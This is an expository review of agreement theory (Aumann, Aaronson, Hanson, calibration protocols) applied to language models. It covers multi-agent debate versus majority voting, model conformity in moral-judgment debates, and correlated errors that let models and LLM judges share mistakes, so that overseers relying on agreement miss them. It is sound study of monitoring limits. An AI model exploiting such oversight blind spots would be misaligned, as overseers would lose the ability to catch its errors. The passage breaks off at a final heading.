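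To interpret a message from Bob, Alice samples some states and works out what Bob would have said in each. She then gives less weight to the states in which he would have said something else. But what Bob would have said depends on how he interpreted Alice's earlier messages, and she has to estimate that by simulating his own sampling. Each sample therefore requires more samples, and the tree of samples grows deeper as the conversation gets longer.

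A tiny sampling error can also make Alice send the wrong message if her exact estimate lies almost on the border between "high" and "medium". To fix this, Aaronson has the agents add random noise to what they announce, which hides such errors without preventing agreement. He then proves that the agents can make their conversation almost indistinguishable from one between perfect Bayesians, even to a referee with unlimited computing power who sees the transcript and everything the agents know.

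The work required doesn't depend on n, but it is exponential in

$$\frac{1}{\delta^3\varepsilon^6}$$

If ε and δ are both 0.1, this number is a billion, and the computation required grows exponentially with it. Even for the looser standard that takes 64 messages, the number is 262,144. Aaronson accepts that the procedure isn't practical, though he expects others to improve it. His result is an upper bound, so there may be a way to imitate a Bayesian with much less computation. In Nayebi's framework, limited computation and noisy messages also slow agreement exponentially.

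Limited reasoning is therefore a much better explanation for persistent disagreement than limited communication, at least until someone finds a method that needs less computation. Aaronson gives more weight to the fact that the computation required doesn't grow with the agents' knowledge, and he concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. He instead attributes disagreement to people not sharing a prior. In his view, a person's prior is part of what makes them who they are, so Alice has no obligation to give Bob's prior the same weight as her own.

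Different priors explain disagreement between people better than disagreement between copies of a model. Two copies have the same weights, so a difference in priors can't be what makes them distinct individuals. If they have also seen each other's evidence and still disagree, the leading explanations are limited reasoning and random sampling.

### Bayesian wannabes

Aaronson's limited agents try to hide their errors. Another approach is for agents to take their errors into account. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, studies agents who have a common prior and want to be Bayesians but can't do all the calculations. Each agent's estimate is the exact Bayesian estimate plus an error:

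$$\hat{x}_A = x_A + e_A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = x_B + e_B$$

The errors can be any size and vary from state to state in any way, so the result doesn't depend on a particular theory of how people or machines make mistakes.

Suppose Alice and Bob openly disagree, and both accept that her estimate is at least 0.2 higher than his. Now consider all the situations in which they would openly disagree like this. Because they have a common prior, their exact Bayesian estimates must have the same average over these situations, for the same reason as in Aumann's proof. The whole gap must therefore come from the errors. If ē is an agent's average error over these situations,

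$$\bar{e}_A - \bar{e}_B \ge 0.2$$

Alice thinks her own average error is zero, because if she thought her estimates were too high on average, she would lower them. So she has to conclude that Bob's estimates are too low by at least 0.2 on average. But Bob thinks his own average error is zero for the same reason, so they disagree about Bob's average error by at least as much as they disagree about the original question.

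The new disagreement is about an average error, which covers many possible situations and so is the same number whichever of them is real. Nothing that Alice or Bob has privately observed bears on it, and in principle either could calculate it without looking at the world. Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, contains an early version of the argument and compares this to two people estimating the value of a gold coin. They agree about its height, its radius and the price of gold, but they use different approximations of π. Each knows which approximation the other uses, so they have nothing left to learn from each other about the coin and disagree only about a calculation.

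The full theorem is less tidy, because it allows for agents who only nearly agree that they disagree, and who are only roughly right about when they do. It also requires them to be "savvy", which means that they keep their estimates consistent with an inequality like the one above. Hanson concludes that a lasting, open disagreement must come from one of the following:

- at least one agent doesn't want to be a Bayesian;
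- the agents have different priors;
- they disagree about a pure matter of computation;
- they aren't savvy, or aren't sure that the other is.

The list omits differences in evidence about the world. Such differences can explain why two agents start with different estimates, but not why they keep disagreeing once each knows what the other thinks.

The argument is stronger for copies of a model than for people. Alice may have some reason to think that the miscalculation is Bob's. But two copies with the same context and settings share any tendency to estimate too high or too low, so neither has grounds to think that only the other has it. The higher of two estimates is also more likely to be too high. If the copies' errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, and one estimate is 0.2 above the other, the best guess is that the higher one is 0.1 too high and the lower one 0.1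 too low. Both copies should therefore move to the midpoint, unless one differs in a relevant way, such as having checked its answer by running a program.

Different models can have different average errors. Hanson's agents have to estimate such errors by reasoning about imaginary situations, but an overseer can estimate them from the models' past performance on questions with known answers.

### Calibration in place of rationality

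*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory of agreement on such records. Its main example is a doctor who works with a prediction model. Each day a new patient arrives. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to enter as data, such as how the patient reacts to touch. The two take turns giving a probability until their numbers are within ε of each other, and then they learn the patient's outcome. Neither needs a prior, so they don't need to share one.

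Instead of requiring rationality, Collina and colleagues require a property that they call conversation calibration. An ordinary forecaster is calibrated if events that they give a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. For conversation calibration, this must also hold separately for each number that the other party might have just said. In symbols, let p_t^k be the number stated in round k on day t, and let y_t be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then for every pair of numbers v and v′,

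$$\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\left[p_t^{k} = v\right]\,\mathbf{1}\left[p_t^{k-1} = v'\right]\,(v - y_t) = 0$$

where the sum covers the days on which the conversation reached round k.

Suppose the model predicts 70% on 200 days. The doctor had just said 90% on 100 of those days, and the event happened on 80 of them. The doctor had just said 30% on the other 100, and the event happened on 60 of them. The model is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because the event happened on 140 of the 200 days, or 70%. But it isn't conversation-calibrated, because it should have predicted 80% after hearing 90% and 60% after hearing 30%. It evidently gave too little weight to the doctor's estimates.

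If both parties are conversation-calibrated, then over a long enough series of days they agree within ε on at least a share 1 − δ of them, after at most 1/(δε²) rounds. This is Aaronson's number again, and a version of his argument explains why. If a is one party's number and b is the other's calibrated reply, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(b-y)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(a-b)^2\right]$$

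Every reply that differs from the number before it therefore makes the predictions more accurate on average. Squared error can't fall below zero, so there can't be many large differences. It also follows that longer conversations bring larger gains in accuracy if the parties stay calibrated.

Conversation calibration is a much weaker requirement than Bayesian rationality. Bayesians with a correct prior meet it automatically, but agents that ignore everything in the conversation before the last message can meet it too. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for converting any prediction model into one that approximately meets the requirement, whoever it talks to. In a follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction*, two parties who exchange only their predictions, not the data behind them, become more accurate than either could have been alone.

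An overseer can test this explanation of persistent disagreement. If two instances keep disagreeing by a wide margin on many questions, however long they talk, at least one of them isn't conversation-calibrated. But the test needs a long record of similar questions with known answers. A single unresolved conversation reveals very little, because the guarantee allows for failures on a share δ of the days. Instances also need to find out whether they were right in order to correct themselves.

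In another version of the theory, the parties reach agreement without stating probabilities, by telling each other only which action they recommend. They agree once each considers the other's recommendation almost as good as their own. If they meet a similar calibration condition, this takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds. When ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. But agreement on an action is weaker than agreement on a probability, and the parties can reach it before they have used most of what they know.

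### Agreement before the evidence is in

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, have an example of this that they call chained parity. Two agents must choose between option 1 and option 0. Three hidden numbers, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that option 1 is correct is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3$$

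The example resembles Aaronson's slow conversation, because after the first number, each one matters only in combination with those before it. Suppose b₁ is +1, b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1. The following table compares what the agents say when they exchange probabilities with what they say when they exchange only their preferred options:

| Speaker | Probability of option 1 | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|
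| Alice | 0.70 | 1 |
| Bob | 0.55 | 1 |
| Alice | 0.45 | 1 |

In the first conversation, Bob infers b₁ from Alice's estimate of 0.70, and Alice then infers b₂ from his estimate of 0.55. She combines this with b₃, reaches 0.45, and correctly switches to option 0. In the second conversation, Bob also infers b₁, but he prefers option 1 whether b₂ is +1 or −1. Alice therefore learns nothing from his answer, and her estimate stays at 0.70. They agree on option 1 immediately, and repeating their answers would never change that.

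The second conversation ends with a different choice from the one someone who saw all three numbers would make whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which happens a quarter of the time. This lowers the agents' accuracy only slightly, because even the better option is correct only 55% of the time in these cases. Over all cases, agents who exchange only options choose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who exchange probabilities.

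A probability is useful here only if the listener can interpret it correctly. Suppose Bob makes two errors when he reports his estimate. He gives only four fifths of its true distance from 50%, and he lets Alice's opinion influence him by adding nine tenths of her distance from 50%. In the same case as before, he says 0.72 instead of 0.55. Alice expects either 0.85 or 0.55, so she takes 0.72 as a slightly inaccurate 0.85 and concludes that b₂ is +1. Her final estimate is 0.95, when it should be 0.45.

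Someone with a record of many such conversations could correct this. When Alice says 0.70 and Bob says 0.72, option 1 is correct 55% of the time, so Bob's 0.72 should be read as 0.55. Shi and colleagues prove that, in their example, a correction based on a speaker's report and the previous message can always recover the right number from distortions of this type. They call the procedure post-hoc calibration because it changes the reports without changing the speaker.

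### Language models in a maze

Shi and colleagues then tested the idea on mazes of 6 by 6 squares. Each of two agents sees a random half of the squares, and together they see the whole maze. They exchange four messages before each move, and the last speaker chooses the move. One wrong move ends the attempt. The agents have private information in Aumann's sense, unlike copies in a debate that all read the same question.

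In a controlled version of the experiment, the researchers trained small neural networks on the task. Networks that exchanged probabilities solved more mazes with each round of messages, but those that exchanged only moves did not. When the researchers distorted the probabilities in the same two ways as in Bob's case, performance fell sharply. A correction that used both the current and the previous message restored performance almost completely.

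They also tested four of OpenAI's general-purpose language models: GPT-5, the small models GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and the older GPT-4.1-mini. Each model attempted each of 30 mazes ten times. For three of the models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging recommended moves, and sometimes worse. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with probabilities. A probability can carry more information than a recommended move, but the probabilities these models stated were of little use to the agents that received them.

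The researchers then trained a small neural network to correct the stated probabilities, using 100 other mazes for which the right moves were known. The corrected messages at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds for all four models. They were also much closer to being conversation-calibrated. The network received only the messages, not the mazes, so it couldn't add information about a particular maze.

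But the trained network could learn something about mazes in general. The start was always in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. To find out how much this mattered, Shi and colleagues tried a much simpler correction. Whenever a model favored moving up or left, they replaced its message with a probability of 50% each for down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the trained network. For GPT-5, the trained network did slightly better after several rounds.

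Much of the gain for GPT-5.4-nano therefore seems to come from correcting a bias about directions rather than from communicating finer degrees of uncertainty. This fits Hanson's account fairly well, since agents should correct a known average error. It is weaker support for the idea that calibrated probabilities let models combine their evidence as the agents in the chained-parity example do. The GPT-5 result offers some support for that idea, but the difference was small.

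In repeated sampling, the researchers asked a model the same question ten times and sent the other agent the share of answers for each move. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the trained correction did, but it didn't help GPT-5.4-nano, whose sampled answers were often overconfident. The best type of belief report can therefore differ from model to model, even on the same task.

The most surprising result was that both models' success rates were close to zero in every round when the agents were allowed to say more. Each GPT-4.1-mini agent received the other agent's full response, including its reasoning. GPT-5.4-nano's reasoning isn't visible to users, so the researchers asked it to write a free-form message to the other agent instead. In either case, an agent could have copied out its half of the map, which would have given the other agent the whole maze.

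Limited communication in Aaronson's sense can't explain this, because the agents had room to send everything relevant. GPT-5.4-nano could also understand the mazes, since it solved more than 85% of them when it saw the full map. More likely, the agents didn't send the right information or couldn't use what they received. The prompt may have made this worse by telling them their moves were timed and they should hurry. The researchers also tested full responses on only two models, both small, so stronger models might do much better.

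The experiments measured success, so they don't show how often the agents ended a conversation with different opinions. But they show that two instances of one model can hold all the evidence between them and still fail to combine it. If an operator can't give one instance all the evidence, because it is too long for one context or comes from different kinds of sensors, it makes sense to have the instances exchange probabilities and to correct those probabilities using questions with known answers.

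## Do language models converge when they debate?

Unlike the agents in the maze experiments, the instances in a typical multi-agent debate all read the same question, so none of them has evidence that another lacks. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed this kind of debate in 2023 as a way to make language models more accurate. It works as follows:

1. Each instance answers the question alone.
2. The software copies each instance's answer and reasoning into the others' contexts and asks all of them to reconsider.
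3. The instances answer again, and the exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until they all agree.
4. If they still disagree at the end, the most frequent answer wins.

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reported that copies of a model converge on a shared answer after several rounds of debate, and that this works better than asking one model to correct itself. Later experiments confirm that models usually end up agreeing, but there is much less evidence that the discussion itself improves their answers.

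### Debate compared with a vote

A debate produces several answers and also lets the instances react to them. To separate these two effects, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates with a plain majority vote on the first answers, before any instance had read another's. They ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. In their main version of debate, which they call decentralized, every copy reads every other copy's latest answer. Average accuracy was as follows:

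| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting helped both models, but debating before the final vote reduced the gain. After five rounds of debate, the Qwen copies did worse as a group than one copy working alone.

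Much of Qwen's loss came from two benchmarks. After two rounds, its debates scored 76% on arithmetic, compared with 99% for the vote, and 89% on school mathematics, compared with 94%. On the other five benchmarks, debate matched the vote or scored slightly higher. For Llama, the vote scored higher on five of the seven.

Some earlier results favoring debate may be due to how software extracted the final answers from responses. When Choi and colleagues used an earlier study's extraction rules, debate beat the vote on school mathematics by 75% to 67%. When they told each copy to write its final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94% to 89%.

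Other comparisons also find little advantage for debate. *SLMJury* (2026) used small models to judge whether answers were correct, and every debate did 0.69% to 3.29% worse than its strongest member alone. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) had two models exchange feedback once. They were more accurate than models answering alone in 19 of 21 settings, but they beat models that had reconsidered their own answers in only 9. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a second try, which doesn't require another model.

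### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. If its count for the correct answer is a and its counts add up to S, it gives the correct answer with probability p = a/S. In each round it reads n answers, including its own last one, and adds one to the matching count for each. If c of those answers are correct, its new probability is

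$$p' = \frac{a+c}{S+n}$$

The theorem needs one condition: the agent's p must equal the average p of the agents whose answers it reads. If so, it will read np correct answers on average. Since a = pS,

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{pS+np}{S+n} = p$$

The probability p of a correct answer is therefore a martingale. Suppose five copies each start with a count of 6 for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one, so p is 0.6. If four of them answer correctly, p rises to 10/15, or 0.67. If only two do, it falls to 8/15, or 0.53. On average three do, and p stays at 0.6. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, in which you draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same color.

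Identical copies that all read each other's answers always meet the condition, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. The condition can fail if each copy reads only some of the others. A copy that is less likely to be right than its neighbors can then expect to improve. But the average over the whole group still doesn't change if every copy's counts add up to the same total and each copy reads, and is read by, the same number of others.

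To test the prediction, Choi and colleagues measured how often individual copies were right after each round, before any vote. The averages changed little on most benchmarks, as the theorem predicts. But their measurements start after the first exchange, and the largest change happened during that exchange. A Qwen copy working alone got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, and after one exchange the copies averaged 54%. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. On the other five benchmarks, it changed by less than two percentage points.

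The model therefore describes later rounds better than the first, which noticeably lowered accuracy on the two calculation tasks. The copies either gave up correct solutions after reading wrong ones or made new mistakes with five solutions to read. In the theory of Collina and colleagues, a calibrated reply that differs from the previous number improves accuracy on average, but these copies' revisions reduced it.

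### Agreement by copying

In the counting model, identical copies that read the same answers hold the same beliefs throughout. Their answers differ only because each is a separate random draw, so the copies can keep giving different answers for many rounds. Real debates become unanimous faster than this. In the experiments in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model judged which of two responses was better. At first, the number of copies that were right varied widely from question to question. By the second round, usually either all seven were right or none were.

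An even simpler rule can produce this pattern. Suppose that in each round, every agent copies the last answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. Eventually they will all give the same answer. The chance that this answer is correct equals the share of agents who were right at the start, because each member is equally likely to be copied, whether right or wrong.

Now suppose there are two possible answers and each of five agents is right 60% of the time. If they copy each other until they agree, the group is right 60% of the time. A vote on their first answers is right 68% of the time. The vote does better because it uses five separate attempts, whereas copying gradually replaces them with one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the loss as an effective number of voters. If N agents' answers have correlation ρ, they are worth about

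$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7.

On hard questions, copying is instead more accurate than voting. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, while copying is still right 40% of the time. Debate could therefore look better than voting on a hard benchmark even if no agent had learned anything from another.

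### How this differs from Bayesian exchange

When Aumann's agents talk, the public probability of a fixed claim, such as "it will rain tomorrow", is also a martingale, so it has no predictable direction. In the counting model, the martingale is the probability of whichever answer is correct. For ideal Bayesians who receive useful evidence, that probability should rise rather than stay level.

The earlier example of two models with 70% accuracy and independent errors shows the difference. After the first model answers, an observer gives that answer a probability of 0.70. Averaged over all cases, the observer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.58. After the second model answers, the average probability of the first model's answer is still 0.70, but that of the correct answer has risen to 0.64. The second answer was informative because the second model's errors were independent of the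 first's.

In the counting model, each answer a copy reads is a random draw from a belief it already holds. The draw carries no information about the question, but the copy adds it to its counts anyway. This would be a sound way to estimate how often the copies give each answer, but it is the wrong way to find out which answer is true. An ideal agent that knew it was reading its own copies would ignore the counts.

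But real copies also exchange reasoning, so a copy that finds a proof can show it to the others, who can check it. Every theory in which debate improves accuracy adds some way for good answers to have more influence than bad ones.

### What could favor the correct answer

Hu and colleagues assume that agents are trying to identify the right interpretation of a task, which they call a latent concept. Every response is evidence about the interpretation behind it. If θ is an interpretation, x the task and z₁, …, z_n the responses, an agent's updated belief is

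$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

They prove that debate beats a vote on the first answers under several assumptions, including that the agents' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed and that at least one first response fits the correct interpretation better than any other.

One good response doesn't seem enough to guarantee this. Suppose it is three times as likely under the correct interpretation as under a wrong one, while four other responses are each three times as likely under the wrong one. By the formula, the five responses together favor the wrong interpretation by 27 to 1. The independence assumption is also doubtful for copies of a model, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

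The experimental results in the same paper are mixed. With seven copies and up to ten rounds, debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained on all six of its benchmarks, by between 0.8 and 4.1 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on one set of reasoning problems. Many of the differences are small compared with the margins of error.

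*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) argues that both theories are right, but under different conditions. Debate is neutral if the agents are alike and influence each other equally, and corrective if one of them has a good answer that the others can recognize. In the paper's method, one instance answers alone and consults others only if its token probabilities suggest it is unsure. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% with this method. A vote among seven samples scored 86.4%, and an ordinary debate among three agents scored 74.8% while using more than ten times as many tokens as the paper's method.

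Confidence can also give correct answers more weight during a debate. In the counting example, suppose each correct answer adds 1.2 to its count and each wrong answer only 0.8, because agents are more confident when they are right. If three of the five copies are right, p rises from 0.60 to 0.63 instead of staying level. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that confidence of this kind produces an upward drift. They trained two small models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and consider the other agents' confidence scores, rewarding correct answers and calibration.

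They also tried starting debates with more varied answers, by sampling ten and choosing the five that differed most from each other. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was correct from 79% to 91%. Variety makes it more likely that the agents have a correct answer to find, but it doesn't create a drift.

With both changes, Qwen scored 93.2% on school mathematics, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary vote and 84.7% for an ordinary debate. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for the vote and 33.9% for the debate. Some of the gain could come from the extra training rather than confidence. But Zhu and colleagues also trained models to combine answers without rewarding calibration. The models trained on confidence did better than these in 15 of 16 comparisons among models that started with varied answers.

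Without special training, models' stated confidence may not be reliable enough for this. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of a model debated whether a text supported a claim. Their confidence only weakly predicted whether they were right, and their second-round arguments added little new.

Liu and colleagues trained models to judge arguments instead. They showed a model two of its own solutions to a problem, usually with different answers, and rewarded it if its next answer was correct. In their version of the counting model, an agent adds its own assessment of the arguments to its counts. If δ measures how much more that assessment favors the correct answer than the agent's current belief does, then

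$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p + \frac{\delta}{S+C}$$

where C is the total that the agent adds to its counts in a round. S grows with every round, so the same δ moves the agent less and less. Meanwhile the agents' answers become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. This could explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

Five copies of Qwen3-8B trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 54.2% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when they voted on their first answers, and 53.6% after a round of debate. When the model was trained on debates instead, a round of debate raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.6%. This is good evidence that models can learn to benefit from each other's reasoning. But the same debate-trained model reached 65.0% without any debate when the vote used 32 samples per problem on three of the benchmarks and four on the other.

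### Which models change their answers

Whether two models agree after a debate also depends on how readily each changes its answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, measured this with 1,000 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose dilemmas on which human commenters had disagreed most. Two models at a time each chose one of five verdicts, such as "everyone is at fault", and explained the choice. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. The researchers instructed the models to change their verdicts if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

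| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed their first verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

These percentages are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas. Models can change their verdicts only if they disagree at first, so changes as a share of initial disagreements are more informative. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict 89% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 1% of the time. Over a third of their disagreements lasted all four rounds, as did about a quarter of those between Claude and Gemini.

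GPT-4.1 looks extremely stubborn in these results, but it was the most conformist of the three models when they answered in turn, so that the second could read the first's verdict before giving its own. With Claude first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round. With the order reversed, only about 40% did, well below the 66% that the pair reached without seeing each other's verdicts. GPT-4.1 seems to defer to others before it has given its own verdict and hardly at all afterwards.

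Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated separately how a model's own earlier verdicts and those of other models affected its choice. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had already given that verdict, compared with 4.4 times for Claude and 2.8 times for Gemini. Each other model that had given a verdict earlier in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.2 and Gemini's by 5.2, but hardly changed Claude's.

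When the researchers told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all three revised their verdicts more often but agreed no more often. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest revision rate of any model tested, 45%, and still failed to agree with its partner on 28% to 31% of dilemmas. It sometimes kept switching verdicts without settling on the one its partner had chosen.

These models are now old, and the researchers ran each debate only once. The dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so the results can't show whether a model was right to change its mind. When a pair reached agreement, the values they cited in their explanations had also become more similar, so the models had changed more than their verdicts.

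### Disagreement that outlasts a debate

If an ideal Bayesian keeps its estimate when others disagree, it may have private evidence. Debaters given the same question have no such evidence, so an overseer has no reason to assume that the last holdout is better informed, though its reasoning may still be worth checking.

When copies of one model debate, a split in the last round may be due to chance alone. If five copies each still have a 60% chance of giving one answer and a 40% chance of giving another, all five will match only 9% of the time. Rerunning the whole debate helps to check for this, just as asking a question again helps to check a single answer.

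Models differ in how readily they change their verdicts, and this can affect the outcome of a debate more than the question does. GPT-4.1 almost always refuses to change its verdict, so its refusal is very weak evidence about the dilemma. A change would be more surprising, and it could be good evidence if the model tended to change its mind for good reasons. Testing whether it does requires questions with known answers. The overseer also needs to know which model spoke first, since the same two models might have agreed immediately in a different order.

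More rounds of the same debate are unlikely to help. In these experiments, the instances mostly changed their answers early, and accuracy often fell afterwards. The most useful answers are usually the ones the instances gave before they read each other's. Later answers are partly reactions to those, so counting them as further votes would count the same opinions twice.

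## What does agreement show when models share errors?

An overseer who can't check every answer may put each question to two models and investigate only when they disagree. This misses every error that the models share. Agents with a common prior can agree on something false if the prior is wrong, and models trained on similar text may do the same. The value of their agreement as evidence depends on how often they make the same errors.

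### How often two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. Consider only false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that the two models accept. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The error correlation ρ is, by definition,

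$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{FA} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance. The rest is the extra overlap that comes from correlation.

The error rates also limit the overlap:

$$\max(0,\ p_1+p_2-1) \le \mathrm{FA} \le \min(p_1,p_2)$$

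The better model's error rate is the upper limit on how often two models are both wrong. The lower limit matters for models that say yes too readily. If one accepts 70% of false claims and another accepts 60% of the same claims, they must overlap on at least 30% of them.

The share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{FA}}{\min(p_1,p_2)}$$

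Suppose the two error rates are 10% and 5%:

| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors exposed | Chance that a claim both accept is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 99.4% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 97.3% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% | 94.7% |

The last column assumes that half of all claims are true and that the models wrongly reject true claims at the same rates and with the same correlation. The correlation can't exceed 0.69 because models with different error rates can't be wrong about exactly the same claims. At that maximum, the other model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so it catches none of the better model's errors. Its agreement also adds no assurance, because a claim that the better model accepts on its own is already 95% likely to be true.

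Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models (1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters) on five datasets. They compared the models' yes/no outputs with probes that read the models' activations. Because the models said yes too often, the researchers adjusted each model's threshold so that it accepted as many claims as its probe did. Pairs of models then both accepted 13.3% of false claims, and pairs of probes accepted 9.1%. The probes had less false agreement because they were more accurate, which reduced the overlap expected by chance from 9.3% to 5.4%. The overlap due to correlated errors hardly changed. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate probe in a pair.

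### More accurate models share more of their errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42% compared with 13%. The rate was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even when the researchers controlled for those similarities.

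Random choice is a weak baseline because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Ding used a somewhat stricter baseline that accounts for a model's tendency to favor certain answer letters. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a graduate-level science question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with the 38% expected under that baseline.

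Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each draws its answer from its own output probabilities, and c_exp is the same probability for independent models that are equally accurate. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers, and the average score rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't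 seem to explain the trend.

Shared errors also distort the grades models give each other. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves. In Goel and colleagues' tests, all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of answers from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B.

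Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models averaged 66% accuracy, with an average error correlation of 0.20. If we treat the judges within each group as equally accurate, the false-agreement formula implies that two of the stronger judges are both wrong on about 5% of items, compared with 16% for two of the weaker ones. Agreement between strong judges is therefore more likely to be right. But when one strong judge is wrong, a second disagrees with it only about 40% of the time, compared with about 53% for weak judges.

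Some of this correlation may come from faulty reference answers. Suppose that 3% of them are wrong, and that several accurate judges all give the true answer on those items. If the judges' other errors are independent and each judge has a measured error rate of 8%, their measured errors will still have a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the reference answers for their weaker judges, and the correlation barely changed, but faulty answers matter more for strong judges because they make fewer real errors. Still, Gorbett and colleagues found correlated errors even on simple statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", where the right answer isn't in doubt.

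Sometimes the reference answers are themselves opinions. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why students had failed in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. The two human raters had scored only about 0.6 with each other before they settled their differences, so the models were roughly as close to the human consensus as the raters had been to each other. The models' agreement shows that they interpreted the dialogues similarly, but not that they interpreted them correctly.

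### How many votes a panel is worth

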